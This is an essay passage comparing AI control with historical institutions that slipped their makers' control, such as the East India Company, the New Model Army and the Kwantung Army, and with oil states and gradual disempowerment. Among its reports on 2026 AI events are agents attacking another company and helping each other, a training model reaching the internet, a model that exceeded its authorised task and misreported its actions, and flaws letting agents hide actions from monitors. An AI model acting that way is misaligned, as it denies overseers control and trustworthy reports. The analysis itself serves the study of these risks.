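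Ending the monopoly worked because other merchants were eager to take the Company's business and had good reason to complain about it. The equivalent for AI would be to keep other systems ready to replace or monitor the one in use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. But the merchants in Liverpool were the Company's rivals, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face helped each other, so a developer can't assume that one model will report another.

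Nationalisation changes who gives the orders. That was enough when the British Crown took over the East India Company's rule of India in 1858, because most officials stayed on and worked for the Crown. The Dutch state also took over its bankrupt East India Company, and dissolved it in 1799. A government could take ownership of an AI system in the same way, but this would not help if the system had already stopped following its owner's orders.

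### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI developers could still use the most direct means of control, which was to stop the work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training that summer.

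Help Net Security reports that tighter security caused significant costs and delays, and that OpenAI's new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 per cent.

On 20 September, the monitoring soon caught a model in training reaching a public chatbot, although it was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI acted far more quickly than it had on the summer's warning signs, but still more slowly than its own rules called for. Under a policy it announced in August, staff were supposed to pause a run after a likely serious breach unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

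OpenAI then paused all training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

In late September OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) explains that in tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task and did not accurately disclose its actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

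These decisions are good evidence that a developer could still stop its systems without losing more than it could bear. OpenAI took time to notice the problem and decide to act, but the work stopped once it had decided.

They are weaker evidence about more capable systems. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its closed environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A more capable agent might still be able to escape undetected.

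During a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which also helped investigate the July attack, found other weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither had verified the fixes.

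The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is only partly reassuring. OpenAI held the model back because it found in testing that the model misreported its own work. A model better at deceiving people might have passed the same tests and gone on sale.

There may also be more to lose from stopping an AI system in future. OpenAI could do without training and internal use for the 11 days before it restarted them on 1 October. A government that relied on an AI system to defend it against a rival would be closer to the position of Lord North, who had the right to let the Company's charter lapse in 1781 but needed the Company to fight the French.

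## Did states escape the control of those who made them?

Parliament could take India away from the East India Company partly because the Company had a maker, a founding date and a document that set out its purpose. England had none of these. Most European states grew over centuries out of the lands of the most successful ruling families, though some states do have founders, such as the United States, whose constitution a few dozen delegates signed in Philadelphia in 1787. Nobody planned the French state, so it is hard to say that it escaped its designers. An AI system, by contrast, has a developer who can usually say what it was meant to do.

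### A by-product of war

Hobbes wrote as though people had made the state on purpose, as a protector strong enough to keep the peace. He knew that many states had begun in conquest, and said near the end of *Leviathan* that hardly any could justify their beginnings in good conscience. He used the covenant to explain why subjects should obey their state, however it began.

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) that rulers had behaved more like racketeers than like Hobbes's protector. He defined a racketeer as someone who creates a threat and then charges for reducing it. A king who provokes a neighbour and then taxes his subjects for protection against the neighbour's army fits this description fairly well. Tilly allowed that governments also offer other services, which people may find worth the price.

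In his account, a lord fights his rivals to hold and enlarge his land. He has to get the men, food and money for this from the people who live there. To collect taxes regularly he needs assessors, accounts, courts and police, and he must disarm or buy off the local magnates who resist him. He also borrows, which gives him a reason to look after merchants and bankers. If he wins, he has more land to tax and larger rivals to fight. He ends up with a treasury, a permanent army and a body of officials, though he set out only to defeat his rivals.

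Much of this remained after the wars ended. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly describes a general pattern of peacetime taxes settling above their old level. In 1522 the king of France borrowed 200,000 francs from Paris merchants to fight the emperor Charles V. By 1715 war borrowing had raised the national debt to about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of royal revenue.

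This is drift, and it resembles the East India Company's use of Bengal's taxes to pay for more troops. However, Tilly admitted that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, tested part of the theory by matching records of wars with maps of European borders from 1490 to 1790. They found a strong link between war and the growth of the great powers, but little sign of a drastic process driven only by conquest. The political scientist Scott Abramson, whose border data they used, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that states were getting smaller on average and that larger ones were more likely to perish, and he thought trade and economic conditions explained more than war did. Other scholars credit royal marriages and inheritance rules.

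Cederman and colleagues test Tilly's theory more directly than Abramson does, because they connect changes in borders to wars. But rulers intended to gain territory. The interesting part of Tilly's theory for a comparison with AI is that tax offices and bureaucracies grew up without anyone intending to build a state, and we cannot determine from maps whether that is true.

### What escape means without a maker

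Owning the farm entitled the landowner to dismiss her steward, even though she hadn't made him. Similarly, people may be entitled to correct their government even if nobody designed it.

Tilly borrows from the economic historian Frederic Lane a way of asking whom a government works for. Suppose a prince can keep out enemies and keep his subjects in line for 50 million pounds a year, and collects 75 million in taxes, leaving a surplus of 25 million. If citizens effectively own the government, they will want both the costs and the surplus kept low. A monarch will want the largest possible surplus. Officers and officials who own the government they run will want a large surplus and high costs, because the costs include their own wages. Tilly likens this arrangement to a military junta. So even a state that nobody designed can escape control if the people who run it on behalf of others start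 running it for their own benefit.

For most of European history, ordinary people had no control over the state to lose. In Tilly's account, they gained it later, because rulers needed their taxes, loans and service. When people resisted, rulers conceded courts, assemblies and guarantees of rights. Tilly was more worried about newer states whose armies received their weapons and training from abroad, because their officers had never had to bargain with the population. Rulers who live on oil revenue are in much the same position.

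States have such a long history that it is difficult to find the moment when anyone lost control of one. That moment is easier to find with an army, because a government creates the army, gives it orders and can see whether it obeys.

### The New Model Army

In early 1645 the English Parliament was not winning its war against King Charles I. Parliament created a single national army of about 22,000 men, the New Model Army, and required its members to give up their military commands. Oliver Cromwell, an MP and cavalry commander, received an exemption. The army won the decisive battle at Naseby that June, and the war ended within a year.

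Parliament then had an expensive army it no longer needed. In the spring of 1647 the majority in the House of Commons wanted to send some soldiers to Ireland and disband most of the rest. Parliament owed the infantry about 18 weeks' pay and the cavalry about 43, but it offered six weeks' pay, later eight. The soldiers also wanted protection from prosecution for things they had done in the war. When they drew up a petition to their general, Parliament declared that anyone who persisted with it was an enemy of the state.

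The regiments elected representatives, known as agitators. In early June a junior officer, George Joyce, took the king from the custody of Parliament's commissioners, and the army bound itself not to disband until Parliament had met its grievances. It set up a council of senior officers and elected soldiers. On 14 June it announced that it was "not a mere mercenary army", and that Parliament's own declarations had called it to defend the people's rights. In List's terms, the army was becoming a group agent. It had a procedure for forming views, and a justification for acting on them that it had taken from Parliament, its maker.

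Bringing the army back under control probably became too difficult at about this point. In April, Parliament could have paid the arrears and granted the legal protection, and many of the men might have gone home. By the middle of June, Parliament could disband the army only by defeating it. Its leaders tried to raise another force in London, but that force dispersed when the army marched in that August. Pay was the easiest remedy Parliament ever had, but it may not have been enough even in April, since soldiers and MPs also disagreed about religion and about what to do with the king.

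In 1648 the army won another war against the king's supporters. On 5 December the Commons voted by 129 to 83 to keep negotiating with the king. The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood at the door with soldiers and a list of names, arrested some of the members and turned many others away. Those who remained, later nicknamed the Rump, set up the court that sentenced the king to death. In April 1653 Cromwell lost patience with the Rump, brought musketeers into the chamber and sent the members home.

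Parliament was divided, so the army did not simply overthrow its maker. In 1647 the Speakers of both Houses and dozens of members fled to the army for protection from a London mob. In 1648 some officers wanted to dissolve Parliament, but their allies among the MPs preferred a purge. One part of Parliament had used the army against another, and in 1653 it found that it had no protection against the army either.

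The escape was also temporary. After Cromwell's death the generals quarrelled, and in early 1660 one of them, George Monck, marched his troops from Scotland to London and let the excluded members return. A new Parliament restored the monarchy and raised taxes to pay the soldiers what the state owed them. Most of the regiments then disbanded peacefully. The army came back under control partly because it was made up of people, who could fall out with each other and wanted to be paid.

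### The Kwantung Army

Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and gained a railway in southern Manchuria, in north-eastern China, along with the right to guard it. By 1931 the guard force, called the Kwantung Army, had roughly 10,000 men. In June 1928 some of its officers murdered Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese commander who controlled Manchuria, while Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Giichi, was negotiating with him.

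The Allies later tried Japan's leaders before the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (IMTFE). According to a chapter of its 1948 judgment, IMTFE's *The Military Domination of Japan and Preparations for War*, the Army General Staff blocked Tanaka's attempt to discipline the officers, with the war minister's support. Tanaka's government fell in July 1929. The constitution had made his task harder because the chiefs of staff answered directly to the Emperor, and the war minister could go to the Emperor without asking the prime minister.

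The next government used its control of the budget to reduce the size of the army, and it ratified a treaty limiting the navy. In November 1930 an assassin fatally wounded the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi. A few months later, staff officers planned a coup to make the war minister, Ugaki Kazushige, head of a military government. Ugaki refused and the plot collapsed, but according to the IMTFE it was he who fell into disgrace with the army and retired.

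By the summer of 1931 many people in Tokyo had heard that officers were planning something in Manchuria. The foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, had confidential reports that the Kwantung Army was gathering troops and ammunition. On 14 September the Emperor told the new war minister, Minami Jirō, to stop the scheme. Minami sent General Tatekawa Yoshitsugu to Manchuria with the order.

Tatekawa reached Mukden at one in the afternoon on 18 September. Colonel Itagaki Seishirō, one of the plotters, took him to dinner at an inn. Tatekawa mentioned that their superiors were worried about the conduct of the young officers, and Itagaki suggested discussing it the next day. At about ten that evening, an explosion on the railway did so little damage that the next train passed over the broken rail and arrived on time, but the army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks at half past eleven.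 The IMTFE found that Tatekawa later told a friend he had not wanted to interfere. He had listened to the gunfire from the inn, where geisha were entertaining him, and then slept soundly until morning.

The order failed because the man carrying it sympathised with the people it was meant to stop.

The cabinet ordered the army not to widen the conflict, and on 24 September it passed a resolution denying that Japan had territorial aims in Manchuria. Almost every day Minami reported further advances that broke his own assurances. There were rumours that the Kwantung Army would declare independence if the cabinet did not cooperate. On 12 December the prime minister, Wakatsuki Reijirō, resigned, admitting that he could not control the army. His successor, Inukai Tsuyoshi, opened secret talks with China about a gradual withdrawal, but had to abandon them when the army's supporters found out. In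 February 1932 the army's new state of Manchukuo declared its independence. In May naval officers shot Inukai dead in his official residence.

By December 1931 a prime minister who tried to correct the army risked a coup, a split in the armed forces and his life. The better opportunity was in 1928 and 1929, when Tanaka needed to punish only a small number of officers for a single murder. After he failed to do so, others could expect to get away with disobedience if it succeeded.

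In *Curse on this country*, the historian Danny Orbach traces the army's disobedience further back, to a series of decisions that gradually weakened the government's control, though each seemed reasonable at the time. A developer that gives an AI agent a little more access each month to save its staff time may be making the same sort of mistake.

The IMTFE also found that the General Staff had approved the Mukden plot, although army leaders in Tokyo agreed to drop it after the Emperor's warning. The army in Manchuria was therefore not simply defying headquarters. Historians still disagree about how much it acted alone. Sadako Ogata stressed that officers in Manchuria took the initiative and defied orders, while James Crowley thought they shared the civilian leaders' general aims. If Crowley is right, the cabinet lost more control over when and how Japan expanded than over whether it did.

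The army could still sometimes be disciplined. In February 1936 rebel soldiers killed several leading politicians and occupied the centre of Tokyo. The Emperor insisted that the army put them down, and it did so within four days and executed the ringleaders. But by then the generals also wanted the revolt put down, and they had more influence over the government afterwards than before.

### Why officials are hard to replace

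A state can also become hard to correct without a mutiny. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that a fully developed bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. Its officials are trained specialists who each handle part of the work, follow written rules and keep the files. The people they govern come to rely on that work every day, and if the officials stopped, nobody else would know how to pay the pensions or run the railways.

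Weber thought this gave officials an advantage over their political masters as well. A minister is an amateur compared with the permanent, expert officials in his department, who can strengthen their position by keeping what they know secret. Even an absolute monarch depends on them. In Weber's view, the Russian tsars could seldom achieve anything lasting that their bureaucracy disliked.

The American occupation of Iraq shows the danger of ignoring this advice. In May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and removed senior members of the ruling Ba'ath Party from public jobs. Hundreds of thousands of armed men lost their livelihoods, ministries lost many experienced managers, and some of the dismissed soldiers joined the insurgency that followed. The Americans had enough authority and firepower to remove the old officials, but they still needed them to govern the country.

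Although bureaucracies are hard to remove, Weber observed that they will work for almost anyone who gains control of them. An invading army can replace the people at the top and keep most of the other officials working, and France kept much the same administration through several changes of regime after Napoleon. The obedience of bureaucracies is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears an AI system with goals of its own, but less so to anyone who fears that the wrong person will seize a very capable and obedient system.

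### How people have restrained states

The opposing evidence is considerable. Parliament remembered the New Model Army, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. From the same year, the laws Parliament passed to let officers discipline their men expired after a short period, usually a year. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at once. Like the East India Company's charter, these permissions lapse unless legislators renew them, which they have nearly always done.

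The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people at the end of the Second World War to about 1.6 million two years later, although wartime growth tends to persist. British voters removed Winston Churchill from office within three months of victory in Europe. In 1952 President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. When the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do this, he returned them the same day, although the court had no soldiers to enforce its ruling.

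Unlike Tanaka, Truman succeeded in disciplining an officer. In April 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, was enormously popular at home and had publicly challenged the president's policy towards China. MacArthur gave up his command and went home. An important difference was that the most senior American officers supported the dismissal, whereas Japan's General Staff protected the men who had killed Zhang. Both countries had constitutions, parliaments and budgets, but their civilian leaders could discipline an officer only if other officers cooperated.

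Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) explains why such restraint is uncommon. It compares the power of a state with the power of its society, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, vote and refuse. A state much stronger than its society becomes despotic. Where society is much stronger, or is bound by custom and feuds, there may hardly be a state at all, and people have no protection from each other. Liberty is possible in the corridor between these conditions, where state and society are roughly balanced. The book calls a state in this corridor a "Shackled Leviathan".

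To stay in the corridor, a country needs its society to become better at watching and restraining the state as the state becomes more capable, which can in turn push the state to improve. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay where she is. Germany's Weimar Republic had an energetic society and a capable state, but it still fell out of the corridor in 1933.

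Runciman borrows the corridor in *The Handover*. It suits his subject because it treats control as a matter of relative strength and speed and does not require a designer. It is less useful for prediction, because it is hard to measure a society's power beforehand and know how close the edge is, even if a historian can say that Japan was leaving the corridor in 1931. The theory also assumes that society can keep up. Parliaments and courts took centuries to gain their present powers, and people may not have as long to develop equivalents for AI systems.

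Citizens also have reason to keep control of their state because they pay for what it does. In October 2010 Germany made its last payment on bonds issued to finance its reparations for the First World War. Almost nobody who paid the taxes that funded it had been alive during that war. In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), the political theorist Sean Fleming uses Hobbes's theory of the artificial person to explain how citizens could fairly be liable for such a debt without being guilty of the acts that led to it. On his account, the debt belongs to the state, which remains the same person when its government changes, but the state can pay only through its members.

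The argument is weaker where people never really authorised their rulers. It would be harsh to make a dictator's subjects repay the loans he took out to buy weapons to use on them. People can also have to answer for an artificial agent without controlling it, as German taxpayers did in 2010 for decisions made in 1914.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most dangerous things states have made, and they are dangerous even when leaders keep control of the state. American officials ordered the atomic bomb, scientists and soldiers developed it, and in August 1945 the air force dropped two on cities it had been told to attack, killing at least 100,000 people. After the second, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission, and the military complied.

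Governments held about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and hold about 12,000 now. In 1961 the White House asked the US Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people their plan for general war would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who drafted the question, recalled that the answer was 275 million deaths at first, rising to 325 million within six months. If the president had given the order and everyone else had done their jobs, the plan would have been carried out without anybody mutinying, misreading an instruction or exceeding their authority.

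The fall in the number of warheads since 1986 shows that leaders can reduce such a danger when they agree to. Acting alone is much harder. Tilly wrote that before the twentieth century, a European state that neglected war was likely to disappear, and leaders of nuclear states have reasoned in a similar way. They command their own forces but cannot order their rivals to disarm, so all of them may keep weapons that they would prefer did not exist. An AI developer that fears its competitors can be in the same position even when its own systems follow instructions exactly.

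On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no proof that the system was wrong, but he thought a real attack would involve more missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, which it was. A perfectly obedient officer, or a program that did only what its instructions required, would have reported an attack.

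## What happens when an institution no longer needs people?

Stanislav Petrov was able to question a Soviet missile warning in 1983 because the early-warning system still needed a duty officer. AI could let armies, tax offices and companies operate without people like him. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies this way even if no AI system ever rebelled.

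Companies and governments would drift into no longer needing people. They would replace people one job at a time, each time for an ordinary reason, until nobody could reverse the process.

### How being needed protects people

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument from the claim that economies, governments and cultures now produce roughly what people want. They call such systems "aligned", a word AI researchers normally use for software. They do not mean that the systems are just or satisfy everybody.

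People keep institutions working for them by deliberate means such as voting, striking and boycotting, but they are also protected because institutions need them. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think the protection that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has lived without it.

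Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. Tilly thought European rulers conceded rights to their subjects because they had much the same needs. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its secret police, and they may stop protecting it if it treats their families badly enough.

Culture depends on people as well. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear when their communities fail, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to spread a cultural pattern. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other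 companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

If AI takes over the work, deliberate means of control such as voting also weaken. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. The government would risk much less if AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets. People could still vote, but they would have few ways to make the government accept the result.

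Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some harmful behaviour, and that AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. A company that profits from addictive products, for example, could make them more addictive. Problems in one system can also spread to others, as when tobacco companies used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes.

In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences than ever but are marginal within the states around them. In the worse outcome, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

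Competition is the main reason to expect institutions to replace people with AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that does not, and a government that keeps human analysts may fear a rival that has replaced them. People may also stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which makes them easier to replace. Early wage gains could be misleading. In a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

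The argument is weakest in its account of the past. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved but did not serve those people's interests. The East India Company needed Bengal's peasants to pay its taxes, yet it raised those taxes during a famine. Dependence helps people only if they can withhold what the institution needs without ruining themselves first, which the peasants could not do.

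Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while depending on people, but say that systems that fail to meet basic human needs eventually collapse. The famine eventually hurt the Company, but only after killing a million people or more. So the argument applies best to citizens who can strike, vote or move away, who also have the most bargaining power to lose.

### A state that lives on AI firms

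Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. Over twenty years, AI takes over most of the work. The government still collects £100 billion, but most of it now comes from AI firms, and half of that comes from the largest one. All the figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | £80bn | £20bn |
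| Taxes on AI firms | £10bn | £70bn |
| Other revenue | £10bn | £10bn |
| Loss if all workers strike for a month | £6.7bn | £1.7bn |
| Yearly loss if the largest AI firm moves abroad | £5bn | £35bn |

In a state that no longer needs people's work, a finance minister worries about the largest AI firm instead of strikes, and she has less reason to pay for education. If £1 billion spent on training once brought in £1.2 billion in taxes on higher wages, it might now bring in £0.3 billion. She may still build schools because she cares about children, even though the extra taxes no longer cover the cost.

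Voters who have lost their wages might elect a government that promises to share out AI taxes as a monthly payment. This is sensible, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state. People would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

The largest firm then asks for an exemption from safety inspections and hints that it might leave if refused. It also makes the AI assistants that give most people their news. An opposition party that wants to refuse the exemption has to explain which monthly payments it would cut, so many voters sincerely support the firm. The firm grows, the taxes it pays become a larger share of government revenue, and its next request is harder to refuse. This can happen without anyone rigging an election or any AI system disobeying an instruction.

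The outcome depends on how easily the firm can leave. Data centres and power stations are hard to move, and a government that taxes ten competing firms can afford to lose one. The government could also buy shares in the firms or give shares to its citizens. But even a government with more bargaining power than the firms would depend less on its citizens than before, and the citizens would still need some way to control it.

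### What oil did to governments

Some governments already live on money that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and so has less need to tax its own people. Oil suits this arrangement because extracting it takes few workers and the government can easily collect the proceeds.

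Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether a country's exports of oil and other fuels, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic its government was five years later. He used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and scored their governments from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. He accounted for each country's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

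He found that depending on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points. Equal dependence on other minerals would lower it by 2.1 points. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and the money goes mostly to private owners.

Oil harmed democracy more in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oilfield producing $10 billion of exports a year. His model predicts that the country's democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its income per head was $800 before the discovery, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

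Ross also tried to find out why oil has this effect. One possibility is that people who pay little tax demand less say in government. When he took account of how far governments relied on taxes on goods, incomes and profits, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent. It fell by 6 per cent when he took account of military spending, a rough measure of repression. Either mechanism may explain part of the effect, but most of it remained. The political effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. Ross cites the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in that region had ever led to demands for democracy, though they had led to revolts.

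Ross's result is also difficult to apply to AI because he counted taxes on company profits among the taxes that go with democracy. He would therefore have classed the imaginary state above with heavily taxed countries, not with Kuwait. If paying taxes leads people to demand a say in government, the owners of the AI firms would have the strongest claim to one.

### Did oil really cause it?

Ross mostly compared countries with each other, so something else about the oil exporters might explain their lack of democracy. For example, a country with a long history of despotism may have few other industries, which makes oil a larger share of its economy. Comparing each country with itself over time can reduce this problem. Ross reports in a footnote that when he did so, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

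The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled much longer historical records, some going back to the nineteenth century, to follow countries from before they had oil. They asked whether a country became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals, compared with how it would probably have developed otherwise. They found no such tendency, and many of their tests suggested that resources had helped democracy slightly. Venezuela, for instance, became a democracy in 1958 while it depended on oil.

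In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent similarly found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on political rights or civil liberties. They used several measures of democracy and several methods of following countries over time.

Ross and the economist Jørgen Juel Andersen replied to Haber and Menaldo in 2014, arguing that the long records mixed two periods. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the profit themselves. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered democracy after this change but not before.

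If they are right, the political effect depends on whether the government receives the money, so a large AI industry could have little effect on a country's politics until the state relied on it for revenue. But a theory that works only after the 1970s rests on a few decades of history, and many of the oil states in those decades were neighbours with similar monarchies. Oil money probably helps some autocrats stay in power. There is much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies, which is the change citizens of rich democracies would have to fear from AI.

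### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the oil theory to AI more directly. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their power. If AI can do all the work, the first reason disappears. They doubt it would help much that parents will still want human teachers, because the government would have less reason to fund schools.

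Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. As taxes on AI companies approach those shares of revenue, they would say the curse is taking hold.

They expect it to be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, so a sensible ruler has some reason to educate people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, but AI and robots could eventually do those jobs.

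Norway is a counterexample to their warning sign. By their own figures, it gets a large share of its revenue from oil, yet it is one of the world's most democratic countries and has a generous welfare state. It was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people heavily. If a government got a high share of its revenue from AI companies, that would therefore be a reason to check whether citizens still had ways of controlling it, but would not prove that they had lost them.

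### Companies that trade with each other

Kulveit and colleagues also quote an earlier scenario by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which companies stop needing people even as customers. A company automates its management to act faster. It can then close deals more quickly with other automated companies, so it prefers to trade with them. Eventually the mines, steelworks, robot factories and power companies buy enough from each other to keep going without human workers or customers. Critch and Russell call this a "production web". Its companies have no commercial reason to protect anything people need, and in the scenario they eventually become harmful.

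Competition could lead directors to allow this. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week to check that it is still doing what they want. Rival boards meet theirs once a month and their companies react faster, so this board switches to monthly meetings, then yearly ones. The chief executive warns that it will follow the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to carry on. Each board would like every company to slow down, but none wants to do so alone.

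One answer is that this is ordinary misalignment, and researchers should fix the system, because an AI chief executive that pleases the directors each quarter while leading them to their deaths is not doing what they want. Critch thinks the companies need an agreement with each other more than better software. Which view is right depends on whether the harm comes from one company or many. If an honest chief executive told the board that its own factory would kill the directors within a year, they would presumably close it. But if a thousand factories each polluted the air a little, every board could hear an honest warning and still leave it to the others to act.

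Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. These numbers are his personal judgement and don't follow from the scenario. A complete industrial economy that runs without people would require a great deal of robotics, and people would have many chances to interfere while it was being built.

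Runciman argues that states and corporations have never fully escaped their human origins because they are made of people, but that AI may let them. He thinks states, corporations and AI systems, all of them inhuman, may have more in common with each other than with us, and he worries that they might cooperate without considering human beings. He also expects states and corporations to fight over who controls AI, and concludes that people will have to pick sides.

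An alliance is more likely when each side has something to gain. Resemblance is a poor reason to expect one, since states have much in common and often go to war with each other. In the imaginary state above, the government gets revenue and the firm gets its exemption, so they have reason to cooperate even if neither has planned to exclude the public and the AI systems have no goals of their own.

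Runciman's advice to pick sides is more useful than his suggestion of a natural affinity, because people who follow it have to ask which artificial agent they could more easily correct. In a democracy, many would choose the state because they can vote its leaders out. Someone under a dictatorship might reasonably prefer a foreign company that she can stop using.

### Would people knowingly give up control?

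Critics of the argument expect selfishness alone to keep some people in charge, because shareholders do not want to lose their money and ministers do not want to lose power. The owners of a company can let AI make every business decision and still decide how to spend the profits. Before changing how the company is run, they can also ask an AI system whether the change would leave them powerless.

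The usual reply is that competition would put careful institutions at a disadvantage. If one company tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and another gives the same instruction but adds the condition that people must stay in charge, the first has more options and may win.

How much this matters depends on how far human supervision sets a company back. If a supervised company started level with its rival and fell 1 per cent further behind each year, it would be about three-fifths of the rival's size after fifty years. That is a serious loss, but the company would still exist unless the rival could take its property or drive it out of business. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether courts and governments still protect the weaker party.

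Owning property may not be enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the landowners stayed rich for generations despite losing influence, so the example is milder than it sounds.

Governments could also stop the race. A few countries control most of the computing power and wealth that advanced AI requires, which makes an agreement easier. The nuclear powers have also so far avoided destroying each other. But leaders find it easier to act on a clear emergency, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused some of its training after its agents broke into another company. A slow loss of influence might never cause such an emergency.

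Even if selfishness keeps people in control, those people may be few. If five hundred shareholders and officials direct all of a country's AI systems, the country has not handed power to machines, but everyone else in it may be just as powerless as if it had. The objection is a strong reason to doubt that humans will lose control entirely, but it gives little assurance that ordinary citizens will keep any power.

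She might do better with a capable and loyal AI system of her own, which could explain laws too complicated for her to read, negotiate for her and warn her when a policy would reduce her influence. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their own proposals.

It is difficult to make AI assistants loyal to the citizen who uses them, because present-day assistants also follow rules set by their developers, who must obey the law. Suppose a citizen asks her assistant whether citizens are losing control of the government. It truthfully tells her that they are and that only major reform would help, but says it cannot help her organise an unlawful strike. The assistant is honest and does what its developer intended, but she is no closer to changing anything.

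### Can a welfare state outlast the need for workers?

Retired people do little paid work and could not win concessions from a government by going on strike, yet many rich democracies pay them generous pensions. This suggests that people can be well treated without being economically useful, provided they can vote.

Oil states provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and both later received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, the rate fell from 263 to only 109.

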